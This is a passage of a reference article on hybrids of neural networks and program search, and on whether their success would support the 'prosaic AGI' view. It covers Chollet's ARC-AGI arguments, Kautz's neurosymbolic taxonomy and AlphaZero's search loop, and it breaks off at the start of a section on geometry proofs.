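# Hybrids of deep learning and program synthesis, and whether their success would confirm that existing methods suffice for general AI

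## The two theses and what a hybrid combines

Hybrid artificial intelligence (AI) systems of this kind combine two research traditions, deep learning and program synthesis. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers, on data. Program synthesis automatically searches for a computer program that fits given examples or a specification. In a typical hybrid, a neural network proposes programs or parts of programs, and an ordinary computer runs them and checks the results.

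Hybrids of deep learning and program synthesis matter to a disagreement about general AI, meaning a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Some researchers expect today's methods to get there with more computing power and steady refinement. Others think something basic is missing. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, holds that general AI needs neural networks together with a discrete search over programs. If such a hybrid succeeded, both camps could say it supported their view, since it could be described either as deep learning with a familiar addition or as the missing idea. Judging between them requires knowing how the parts work and exactly what each camp claims.

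### How neural networks learn

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. The adjustable numbers are called its weights, and gradient descent is the usual way to set them. A training program measures how wrong the output is, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it a small step that way.

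If a network multiplies its input by a single weight *w*, and the input 2 should give 6, then *w* = 1 gives an output of 2 and a squared error of 16. The slope of the error is −16, so subtracting one tenth of the slope from *w* raises it to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the squared error 0.64. Another step brings *w* to 2.92, close to the right value of 3. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way. The method works because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error.

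A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. Most then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In recent models, much of this training shapes the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. Engineers also use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robots.

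### Symbols, programs and search

A symbol is a separate item with a fixed identity, such as the digit 7, the command "sort", or the statement that Alice owns a certain house. Rules apply to symbols exactly or not at all. A neural network instead represents a concept as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar concepts. In his lecture *The Third AI Summer*, Henry Kautz (2021) counted this way of capturing similarity among the lasting insights of deep learning, since most real-world reasoning depends on similarity.

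Program synthesis works with symbols. Suppose the task is to find a program that turns the list 3, 1, 2 into the list 6, 4, 2. The programmer first chooses a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of problem. The DSL here has four operations: sort the list in ascending order, reverse it, double every number, and drop the first number. A computer can then try every combination. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 programs of three steps, and three of them work. All three sort the list before reversing it, and they differ only in when they double the numbers. These programs work just as well on a list of a thousand numbers, and a person can read them.

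This is discrete search: looking for a solution by trying combinations of separate elements. Gradient descent doesn't directly help, because nothing lies between "sort" and "reverse", so there is no slope to follow from one to the other. The number of possible programs also grows exponentially with their length. With *k* operations there are *kⁿ* programs of *n* steps, so the toy language above yields about a million programs of ten steps, and a language of a hundred operations yields 10²⁰. Computer scientists call this the combinatorial explosion. In 1973 the Lighthill Report, a British review of AI, concluded that the field could never overcome it outside toy problems. By Kautz's account, the report led to the dismantling of AI research in the United Kingdom.

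Search remained in use, and Kautz's lecture traces its improvement from game-tree search in 1952 through the path-finding method A* in 1968 to the logic solvers of the 1990s. Searching over discrete elements is therefore one of the oldest ideas in AI, which matters when a hybrid's supporters or critics call it new.

Language models have also widened what counts as program synthesis. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) applies the term to models that write executable code from a partial specification, such as a request in plain English or a set of examples. In this sense, a chatbot that writes a short Python script is doing program synthesis. It uses a general programming language instead of a DSL, and learned guesses instead of systematically trying every combination.

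### Prosaic AGI

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence, here called general AI) in an essay of 19 November 2016, first titled *Prosaic AI control*. Christiano meant a system that "can replicate human behavior but doesn't involve qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. Christiano's roundup *my recent posts* described the essay's subject as the case in which AI involves no "unknown unknowns". Some later writers date the definition to 2018 because a forum republished the essay that year.

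Christiano gave prosaic AGI a reasonable chance, above 10 per cent, but did not predict that it would arrive. He granted that general AI without new ideas would be a surprise. He argued that if general AI may come from existing methods, safety researchers can immediately start working on how to control it, without waiting to see what it looks like.

The essay's example is a modest hybrid. Christiano suggested that a large neural network might replicate "fast" human cognition, and that coupling it to "simple computational mechanisms" might then give a human-level architecture. He listed short-term memory, long-term memory and attention, followed by "etc." He did not mention search, but it would be odd to exclude it, because programmers had been searching game trees for more than sixty years by 2016, and his criterion concerns new ideas about intelligence and leaves the choice of components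 open.

Christiano also offered a more practical test of the prosaic case, which is whether someone can already write the code and say that it might work with enough computing power and tuning. If nobody can yet write the code, an idea is missing. A project that passes the test still has many unknowns, including the size of the network and the details of its training, but its builders know what those unknowns are.

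New techniques become ordinary after a few years of use, so the claim that existing methods suffice should cover only the methods that existed when the claim was made. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could wait for any breakthrough, count it as an existing method a year later, and say that no breakthrough had been necessary.

### The broad thesis and the narrow thesis

Two claims go further than Christiano did. The broad prosaic thesis is that deep learning, with known additions such as reinforcement learning and search, can reach general AI without a fundamentally new idea. The narrow prosaic thesis is that it is enough to keep scaling language models (using more computing power, more data and larger networks) while training them roughly as they are trained now.

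Language models are a kind of deep learning, so the broad thesis is true if the narrow one is, but the broad thesis could also be true on its own. This would happen if language models stopped improving well short of general intelligence and another kind of deep learning system reached it. For example, an agent that controls a body in a simulated world might become generally intelligent after enough training, even though it started with random weights, never read a sentence, and learned everything by reinforcement learning from the results of its own actions.

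The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have argued for a move in this direction. In their essay *The Era of Experience*, quoted in the post *the era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, they wrote that human data had reduced the need for agents to explore and to build models of the world, and that the field had arguably "thrown out the baby with the bathwater".

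The narrow thesis can mean either that pretraining alone suffices or that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on the same model does. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI agents over single large models, cites a view close to the first reading from a 2022 paper by Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, that "scaling data, compute and parameters" can yield an agent capable at a large number of tasks. From here on, "narrow prosaic thesis" means the second reading unless otherwise stated, because leading developers no longer stop at pretraining, and refuting the first reading would not show that their current approach is insufficient.

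People who expect scaling to suffice rarely insist on a bare model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, treats the sufficiency of scaling as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. It describes the optimistic position as including tool use, document retrieval, chain of thought and incremental improvements to the architecture. That position is the narrow thesis with a harness, the ordinary code around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and runs its tools. Attaching a tool to a language model therefore does not by itself take a system outside the narrow thesis, which depends on whether the model or something else accounts for the progress.

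The review also combines the question of whether scaling will keep delivering gains with the question of whether those gains will add up to general intelligence, though people often treat the two separately. The evidence bears mostly on the first question. It consists of scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of computation used in training. In simplified form, *L* = *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ, where *L* is the error, *C* is the amount of computation, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.05, for example, ten times the computation would multiply the error by about 0.89, and cutting it by another 11 per cent would again require ten times as much.

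Both sides cite the same measurements, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. The optimists in the forecasting review emphasize that the curve has held over several orders of magnitude. *Position* bases its case on the shrinking return, which it calls an inevitable bottleneck. Both descriptions are right. But the curve measures prediction error, and nobody has shown what level of prediction error would amount to general intelligence, so the curve cannot confirm or refute the narrow thesis.

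### How much the label "neurosymbolic" covers

Opponents of the narrow thesis often propose neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as programs, logic or proofs. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus survey the approach and argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need". It is hard to judge the two theses from this literature because the label "neurosymbolic" fits almost anything.

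Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six kinds by how their neural and symbolic parts connect. The category is broad enough to include ordinary deep learning, in which a network takes in symbols such as words and produces symbols as output. In a second kind, a symbolic problem solver calls a network as a subroutine, as the Go program AlphaGo does. In a third, a network passes what it has recognised to a symbolic reasoner, for instance to answer questions about a picture. In a fourth, engineers turn symbolic rules into training examples. Lample and Charton, for example, trained a network on problems in symbolic mathematics paired with their solutions, and it learned to produce answers, though with no guarantee that they are correct. In a fifth, engineers use the rules as templates for structures within the network, as in Logic Tensor Networks. The sixth, Kautz's favourite, is a network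 with a true symbolic reasoning engine inside it, used for problems that need deliberate thought. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Kautz held that no existing system had achieved this last kind. The same paper notes several newer classifications based on other criteria, none of them universally accepted.

If a plain chatbot and a machine that nobody had built are both neurosymbolic, the success of "neurosymbolic AI" would be very weak evidence for or against either thesis. We have to look at how the particular system is built.

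Kautz's plan for the unbuilt machine shows the main engineering difficulty. When the network attends strongly to certain concepts, a decoder turns them into symbols, and the reasoning engine searches over those symbols. Kautz wanted real symbols, not merely compressed lists of numbers, so that the engine could use efficient solvers of the kind that produced a 200-terabyte proof of a problem about Pythagorean triples in 2016. But such an engine is not differentiable. Its output does not vary smoothly with its input, so gradient descent has no slope to follow through it. Kautz did not see this as a problem, because he thought nobody would want to send error signals back through a trillion steps of inference anyway, and the network could learn from the engine's inputs and outputs by other means. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs only a score for the final answer and can adjust the network's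 weights without using the engine's internal steps. A hybrid can thus be trained by known methods even if its symbolic half never learns.

### Three placement questions

This reference uses the following questions to place a hybrid relative to the two theses. The questions were written for this reference, not taken from a source, and the lines could be drawn differently.

1. Does the system acquire its knowledge by gradient descent?
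2. Did its symbolic part already exist, or must somebody invent it?
3. Do results improve when developers add computing power and training to a known recipe?

For the narrow thesis there is a further question: does a language model carry the gains?

A system that learns by gradient descent, uses an existing symbolic method and improves with scale fits the broad thesis, and its success would support it. A system that learns in some other way, through a symbolic method that nobody has invented yet, would be the kind of breakthrough that should be unnecessary if the thesis is right. Many real systems are mixed cases. For example, an existing symbolic component may contain knowledge that people wrote by hand, and the useful question is then how much of the system's performance depends on that knowledge.

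The question about scale has to cover more than computing power, because nearly every search improves with more of it, including the blind trial of all 64 programs in the example above. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from general AI to superintelligence, describes learning as a search through possible models or hypotheses and planning as a search through possible futures. More computing power therefore means more search and, if search is at the heart of intelligence, more intelligence. The paper connects this with Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit computation have tended to beat methods built on human expertise. Read this way, the lesson is a reason to scale, but not a reason to scale neural networks rather than programs. The question therefore also covers training and whether people already know the recipe, since success from running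 a search on a faster computer is weak evidence for a thesis about deep learning if the search learns nothing from its past successes.

A chatbot attached to a pocket calculator is a simple example. The chatbot's knowledge comes from gradient descent, while engineers built the arithmetic into the calculator, a device that existed long before the chatbot and required no new idea. More training improves the combination because the model learns to recognise when a sum is needed, what to type and how to use the result. Toolformer, a method that *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* cites, trains models to do this. The calculator doesn't change, so the gains come from the language model. The pair is neurosymbolic by any ordinary definition, and it easily fits both theses.

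Kautz later argued that a larger version of this arrangement, a language model with reasoning tools, is sufficient for true artificial intelligence. He insists that he means the title of his paper, *Tools Are All You Need* (in Nerode and Liu, 2024, *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*), literally. In his account, the model supplies quick, effortless thinking and the tools supply deliberate reasoning. A network could in principle learn to act as a theorem prover, but he regards building one that way as "computationally perverse".

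Kautz's demonstration used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. The puzzle had three houses in a row, three owners and three pets. The clues were that Alice has the cat, the dog does not live next door to the cat, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. Without the solver, GPT-4 wrote down a valid arrangement, rejected it, and chose one with the dog next door to the cat. Kautz then told the model how to call the solver. GPT-4 translated the puzzle into a formula, a small program passed the formula to the solver, and the solver returned a valid arrangement, with Alice and the cat first, then Charles and the bird, then Bob and the dog.

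However, the solver's guarantee covers only the formula. This formula has a second solution, in which Bob and Charles swap places, but GPT-4 presented the one it had received as the answer. Translation caused more trouble in the next two puzzles. In one, about four ambassadors, GPT-4 left out unstated rules, such as that no two ambassadors share a field of expertise. In the other, it had to determine whether a conclusion follows from certain facts, but it wrote the conclusion into the formula as one of those facts. Kautz fixed both mistakes by adding a paragraph of instructions to the prompt.

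Those paragraphs complicate the first placement question because a person wrote them, so the knowledge in them came from neither gradient descent nor the solver. If further training makes such help unnecessary, Kautz's system fits within both theses, as the calculator does. If each new kind of problem requires another paragraph from an expert, the language model contributes less than it appears to in the demonstration. Kautz expected to need many more such paragraphs, and called for systematically developing prompts that teach models to recognise different kinds of reasoning problem.

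## Chollet's case for searching over programs

Kautz had a language model control the process and call a solver. François Chollet wanted the opposite, with a search over programs controlling the process and neural networks guiding it. His reasons go back to his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on those reasons in a June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. That October, Knoop and Chollet (2024) turned them into a technical plan in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. Mike Knoop is a software entrepreneur who, with Chollet, founded the ARC Prize, a contest to solve Chollet's puzzles.

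### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet's argument starts from his 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Most AI benchmarks instead measure skill itself, meaning how well a system does a given task. Chollet objected that developers can raise skill without making a system more intelligent, either by writing the solution into the program by hand or by supplying so much data that it covers nearly every case. In the extreme, a big enough lookup table could play a game perfectly with no intelligence.

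His formula, stripped of its weights for the value of each task and the level of skill, is

*intelligence* = average over tasks of *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

where *GD* (generalization difficulty) is how far the test situations go beyond what the system practised on, *P* is the relevant knowledge its makers built in, and *E* is the relevant experience it had. If two systems play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is the more intelligent. Chollet defined all three quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would produce certain solutions. No algorithm can compute such lengths in general, so the formula is a guide to designing tests and does not yield a score.

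Patel asked why a model would need to learn efficiently if it can train on everything. Chollet answered that nobody can train on everything, because the world keeps changing. In a world that stayed the same, evolution would have encoded the right behaviour in our genes and we would not need intelligence. He compared skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new ones.

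### Networks as stores of programs

Chollet described a language model as a database of small programs. Training fills it with functions that turn patterns of text into likely continuations. The model has too few weights to store each function separately, so it builds new ones from pieces of old ones, and this compression gives it some ability to generalize. A prompt then works like a query that retrieves one or more programs and applies them. On this view, a larger model does better in exams because it holds more programs, without being more intelligent.

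His evidence was that models failed on easy problems when the details were unfamiliar. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but not nine. The size of the shift doesn't affect the difficulty, so a model that had learned the general method should have handled any shift. Similarly, when asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, models gave the correct answer, *M* + 1, only for common values of *N* and *M*.

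The models that failed in these ways date from 2024. By April 2026, the foundation behind the ARC Prize described the models of that time as excelling at reasoning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). But in the October talk, Chollet concluded from the failures that the inability to adapt was an intrinsic limitation of curve-fitting, and so of all deep learning.

### Two kinds of abstraction

The wider conclusion depends on a distinction between two ways of forming an abstraction. Both involve comparing several cases and dropping the details that don't matter.

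Value-centred abstraction measures how far apart things are on a continuous scale and merges those that are close. This is how a network learns to treat two photographs of cats alike. Chollet associated this kind of abstraction with perception, intuition and pattern recognition.

Program-centred abstraction works by finding exact matches between structures. For example, a routine that adds up restaurant bills has the same steps in the same order as one that adds up monthly rainfall, so a programmer can replace both with a single routine for adding up a list, even though bills and rainfall don't resemble each other. Reasoning, planning and mathematics use this kind of abstraction.

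Chollet held that curve-fitting gives only value-centred abstraction. Gradient descent adjusts a smooth function until it passes close to the training examples, and the function gives plausible values between them. This works for recognizing cats, because a slightly different picture should get nearly the same answer. It works badly for arithmetic, because 67 plus 75 is 142 and an answer of 141 is wrong. Fitting a curve to a million two-digit sums also doesn't ensure that it will add ten-digit numbers correctly, whereas the schoolbook method of adding columns and carrying works for numbers of any length. Chollet thought a curve could never offer more than local generalization, his term for handling new cases close to familiar ones.

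He recommended program synthesis because its strengths and weaknesses are the reverse of those of deep learning:

| | Deep learning | Program synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A smooth function with adjustable weights | A graph of operations from a DSL |
| Learning engine | Gradient descent | Combinatorial search |
| Examples needed | A dense sample of the whole problem | As few as one or two |
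| Main obstacle | Hunger for data | Combinatorial explosion |

Search uses computing power far less efficiently than gradient descent, but the program it finds may work on inputs quite unlike the examples.

Chollet planned to combine deep learning with program search so that each would make up for the other's weaknesses. A chess player calculates only a few moves in depth and chooses those moves by intuition. In the same way, one network would suggest the next step of a program, and another would judge whether a half-finished program looked promising or the search should back up. The outer structure would remain a discrete search. Networks could also turn raw perception into the discrete items that a search needs. In a later talk, The Decoder reported, Chollet added a growing library where the system would store useful pieces of its solutions and reuse them on new problems, as programmers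 do.

### The puzzles, and one of them solved by search

Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours, which the computer receives as digits. The original rules allowed three attempts, which was later reduced to two.

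The rules draw on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children have by about the age of four. Every puzzle is supposed to be unique, so that nobody can prepare for it. There were 400 public training puzzles, 400 public test puzzles and 100 private ones for contests. In 2024 the organisers added another 100 for testing commercial models.

Here is a small puzzle of this type, made up for illustration, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

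```
Pair 1                      Pair 2

0 0 0 0      0 2 0 2        1 1 1 0      2 2 2 2 2 2
0 1 0 0  ->  2 2 2 2        0 0 1 0  ->  2 0 0 2 0 0
0 1 1 0                     0 0 0 0
```

Suppose the DSL has 50 operations on grids. Four of them solve the puzzle: crop the grid to the coloured shape, mirror it left to right, turn blue into red, and put a copy to the right. In the first pair, cropping leaves a blue L-shape of three cells, mirroring makes it face the other way, recolouring makes it red, and copying doubles the grid's width. The same steps produce the output in the second pair.

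An unguided search program would try all 50⁴, or 6.25 million, sequences of four operations. It would run each on the first input, discard those with the wrong output, and test the rest on the second. The second pair is needed because giving the L-shape in the first a quarter turn to the left has the same effect as mirroring it. The shape in the second pair is wider than it is tall, so a quarter turn would stand it on end. Twelve sequences use the four operations above and fit both pairs, because the operations can go in any order as long as cropping comes before copying. The search can apply whichever of these it finds first to the test grid.

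A neural network trained on many other puzzles can shorten the search. The outputs here are red and the inputs blue, so it ranks recolouring high. The outputs also repeat from left to right, which suggests copying. If the network narrows each step to five likely operations, 5⁴ = 625 sequences remain, a ten-thousandth of the original number.

The guided search can miss the solution, because the right operation must be among the network's five choices at every step. If the network includes it nine times out of ten, and only one sequence works, the four-step solution remains in the search only about 66 per cent of the time. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with program length. At ten steps, five choices per step give 9.8 million sequences, more than the unguided search had to try at four. Without the network there would be about 10¹⁷, so guidance lets a search go more than twice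 as deep for similar effort.

### What search achieved without a network

The contest platform Kaggle ran the first ARC competition in 2020. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it attracted 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. The winning program used brute force, trying chains of transformations from a set of 142 that its author had written by hand. The runner-up's language was the same size as the one in the example. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), it had 50 handmade grid operations, and the program searched for successful sequences of them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates. GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model that year, scored zero on the public puzzles.

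The entries did better when pooled. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that 49 per cent of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, mostly by variations on brute-force search. In the October talk Chollet took this to mean that brute force alone could reach at least 50 per cent. That estimate is generous, because the pooled figure credits every guess by every team, and a real solver would have to know which guess to submit.

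The contest supported Chollet's preference for search, but it also revealed a weakness in the benchmark. If exhaustive search can solve half the puzzles, scores reflect computing power as well as intelligence. By Chollet's definition, the winning program is not very intelligent, because its author supplied so much of the knowledge. The author agreed, writing that the solution did not seem to bring general AI any closer.

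ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was the response. It has the same format, but a puzzle may combine several rules, make each step depend on the one before, or apply a rule differently depending on the context. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Longer rules need longer programs, and the number of programs to try grows exponentially with length. People could still solve the puzzles. When the organisers tested 407 members of the public, at least two people solved each puzzle in the final set, and about three quarters of attempts succeeded.

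On a comparable set of puzzles, the 2020 winner, which relied on brute force, fell from 17.0 per cent on the first version to 1.6 per cent on the second. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also fell, from 53 to 3 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found steep drops from one version to the next for program synthesis, neural networks and hybrids alike. All of them had difficulty combining rules, so the drop gives no reason to prefer one method over another.

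### Which premises have lasted

Chollet's definition of intelligence does not depend on any particular technology, and people can reject it. In a dialogue called *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

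The argument is more difficult to use in practice against the two prosaic theses, because they concern what a system can do, not how efficiently it learns. Chollet told Patel that memorisation could automate almost anything that stays the same, potentially including many jobs. So a system might do most of what people do and still lack intelligence in his sense. His definition is relevant to the theses only to the extent that people's work requires them to cope with novelty. Chollet thought that all work requires this every day, especially software development.

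Another premise was that language models cannot learn anything while they are being used. This was true of how they were usually run in early 2024, with fixed weights and quick answers, but it was never true of deep learning in general. Chollet himself noted that a contestant, Jack Cole, had scored about 35 per cent with a small language model of 240 million weights by training it a little further on each test puzzle before it answered. Without that step, Chollet said, it would have scored 1 or 2 per cent.

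Chollet called Cole's method "effectively a form of program synthesis". He reasoned that the model contained millions of program fragments, which the extra training assembled to suit the puzzle. Ordinary search builds long chains from a stock of 100 or 200 operations, whereas Cole's model made shallow combinations from an enormous stock. Chollet expected something in between to work best. But the extra training is gradient descent on a curve. If it can assemble a new program for a new puzzle, the limit on deep learning is one of degree, and it is hard to see why it should be intrinsic.

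Patel found the same weak point when he asked whether the middle layers of a network might already be searching for programs. "Possibly. Why not?" Chollet answered, adding that such a model should then be able to solve ARC puzzles. Patel also mentioned grokking, in which a network first memorizes its examples and, after much more training, learns the rule behind them. Chollet agreed that this was real generalization and said it happens because shorter descriptions tend to generalize better. He still held that a curve could generalize only locally, but the evidence he offered was that language models were failing on ARC.

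By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored more than 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to Vahdati and colleagues. *ARC-AGI-3* now claims only that base language models, which answer without working through the problem first, still do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, and that reasoning at the time of the test made the difference. This keeps Chollet's criticism of scaling pretraining alone but gives up the criticism of deep learning as a whole, since reasoning models are also neural networks trained by gradient descent.

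The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that the high scores partly reflect practice. Developers can have a model invent puzzles of this type, check its solutions automatically, and train on millions of them. In one test, Gemini 3 referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how many puzzles the model would have failed without that data. Chollet told Patel in 2024, before these scores, that he would count a high score from such training as memorisation. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the related question of whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

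Very small networks avoid some of this uncertainty. Vahdati and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights and scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights and scored between 20 and 34 per cent. Neither is a language model or was trained on internet text. CompressARC learns from the individual puzzle by searching for a compact description of it. In Chollet's comparison, gradient descent needs a dense sample of data, but here it makes some progress with a handful of grids. Both models score far below human level, and CompressARC does about as well as the brute-force programs did. Their scores still count against the premise about deep learning as such more directly than a large model's score does, because a huge memory can't explain them.

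Chollet's distinction between two kinds of abstraction has held up better. Li, Hu and colleagues, in a 2025 conference paper, trained one network to write a program that explains a puzzle's examples and another to predict the output grid directly. The networks had the same design and training puzzles, yet they solved different puzzles. Writing programs worked better for exact calculation and combining concepts, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier, perceptual patterns. This is roughly the division that Chollet described. But a neural network wrote the programs, so a system can use program-centred abstraction without being built around discrete search.

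### Merging two fields, or finding something new

In the October talk, Chollet called discrete program search a branch of computer science entirely separate from machine learning, and said that general AI would require merging the two. Both branches were decades old. If engineers only have to combine known forms of search with known forms of deep learning, then a successful hybrid fits the broad prosaic thesis, which explicitly allows for search.

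Earlier in the same talk, Knoop described the gap differently. He said the failure of every existing approach to win the prize was fairly strong evidence that something was missing, "likely something big, and maybe as fundamental as deep learning itself". The broad thesis says general AI doesn't need another idea of that size, so if Knoop was right, a successful hybrid would refute the thesis.

Both statements can be true, because one is about the ingredients and the other is about the difficulty of combining them. Chollet leaned towards Knoop's view when he told Patel that the architecture for deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". Knoop believed that a model of seven billion weights and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could beat ARC. Even a program that small could contain a fundamental idea, since such an idea may take very little code.

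Christiano's test is whether somebody can already write the code. For the puzzles, a programmer in 2024 could write down 50 grid operations, train a network to rank them and start the search, and Ryan Greenblatt had already reached 43 per cent on public puzzles by having a language model write thousands of candidate programs for each. But nobody could write down the operations needed for general AI. Chollet wanted the system to learn them from examples, and neither he nor Knoop gave a procedure that would do this for every subject a person can study. The broad thesis therefore covers a guided search over a language that people wrote in advance, but it covers a machine that invents its own language for any new subject only if known training methods turn out to be enough to produce one.

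## Neural networks that guide an exact search

Chollet wanted intuition to choose the moves and calculation to test them. AlphaGo, a Go program developed by DeepMind, had already combined the two. It used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. Programmers had written its search by hand, and the rules of Go determined exactly what each move would do. AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

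Go is hard for unguided search because its board has 361 points, which allow about 17 billion ways to play the first four moves. AlphaGo's networks learned which moves to consider partly from games by human experts. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, and in 2018 AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its weights start random, so at first both outputs are useless. The program then repeats four steps.

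1. It plays against itself. Before each move it runs many simulations, which together build up a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation follows moves through the tree until it reaches a new position, where the network estimates the value. The program averages this value into the score of every move along the path.
2. It plays a move that the simulations visited often.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result: a win, a draw or a loss.
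4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights. It brings the network's values closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the shares of visits that each move received in the search.

The fourth step works because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, which gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate. Once the network improves, the next search is stronger too. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this as a form of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it.

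Within a simulation, the program has to balance moves that have turned out well against moves it has hardly tried. At each position it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

where *Q*(*a*) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for it, *n*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the total for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much to explore.

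Suppose that 16 simulations have passed through a position with three possible moves, and that *c* is 1. Then √*N* is 4.

| Move | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.6 × 4 / 12 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.24 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.60 |

The next simulation follows C. The network assigned this move a low probability, but the only attempt at it so far went well. If the second attempt leads to a position worth −0.20, C's average drops to 0.10 and its sum to about 0.24, so the following simulation returns to A.

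A, B and C now have 11, 4 and 2 visits, or about 65, 24 and 12 per cent of the total. The network's probabilities were 60, 30 and 10 per cent, so training on this position would raise the probabilities of A and C slightly and lower that of B.

This formula avoids a weakness of the guided puzzle search described earlier, which can never find the solution if the network leaves the right operation off its shortlist. The exploration term of a neglected move keeps growing with √*N*, so the search eventually returns to any move with a probability above zero.

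### How much the search adds

Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero with and without its search after 40 days of training, using Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it used the search. If the scale holds over a gap this wide, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

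AlphaGo Zero's network was still a strong player without search. Its rating was only 89 points below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which used search and 176 graphics processors. But AlphaGo Zero's network had learned by imitating search results, so turning search off during play doesn't show how good the network would have been if it had been trained without search.

The researchers also trained four different networks on the same games and gave each the same search. A newer network design added more than 600 points, and merging the separate networks for moves and values into one added about 600 more. The search had become simpler, because AlphaGo Zero no longer played positions out to the end of the game to evaluate them. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. So most of the improvement over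 AlphaGo came from the network and the way it was trained.

AlphaZero then showed how much a good network can reduce search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program whose rules for judging positions came from human experts. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. The researchers trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go, but used the same algorithm and network design for all three.

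### Geometry

Finding a proof is like playing a one-player game in which the legal moves are valid steps and the player wins by reaching the theorem. But there may be infinitely many moves. In geometry, for example, a proof can add any new point or line to the figure.

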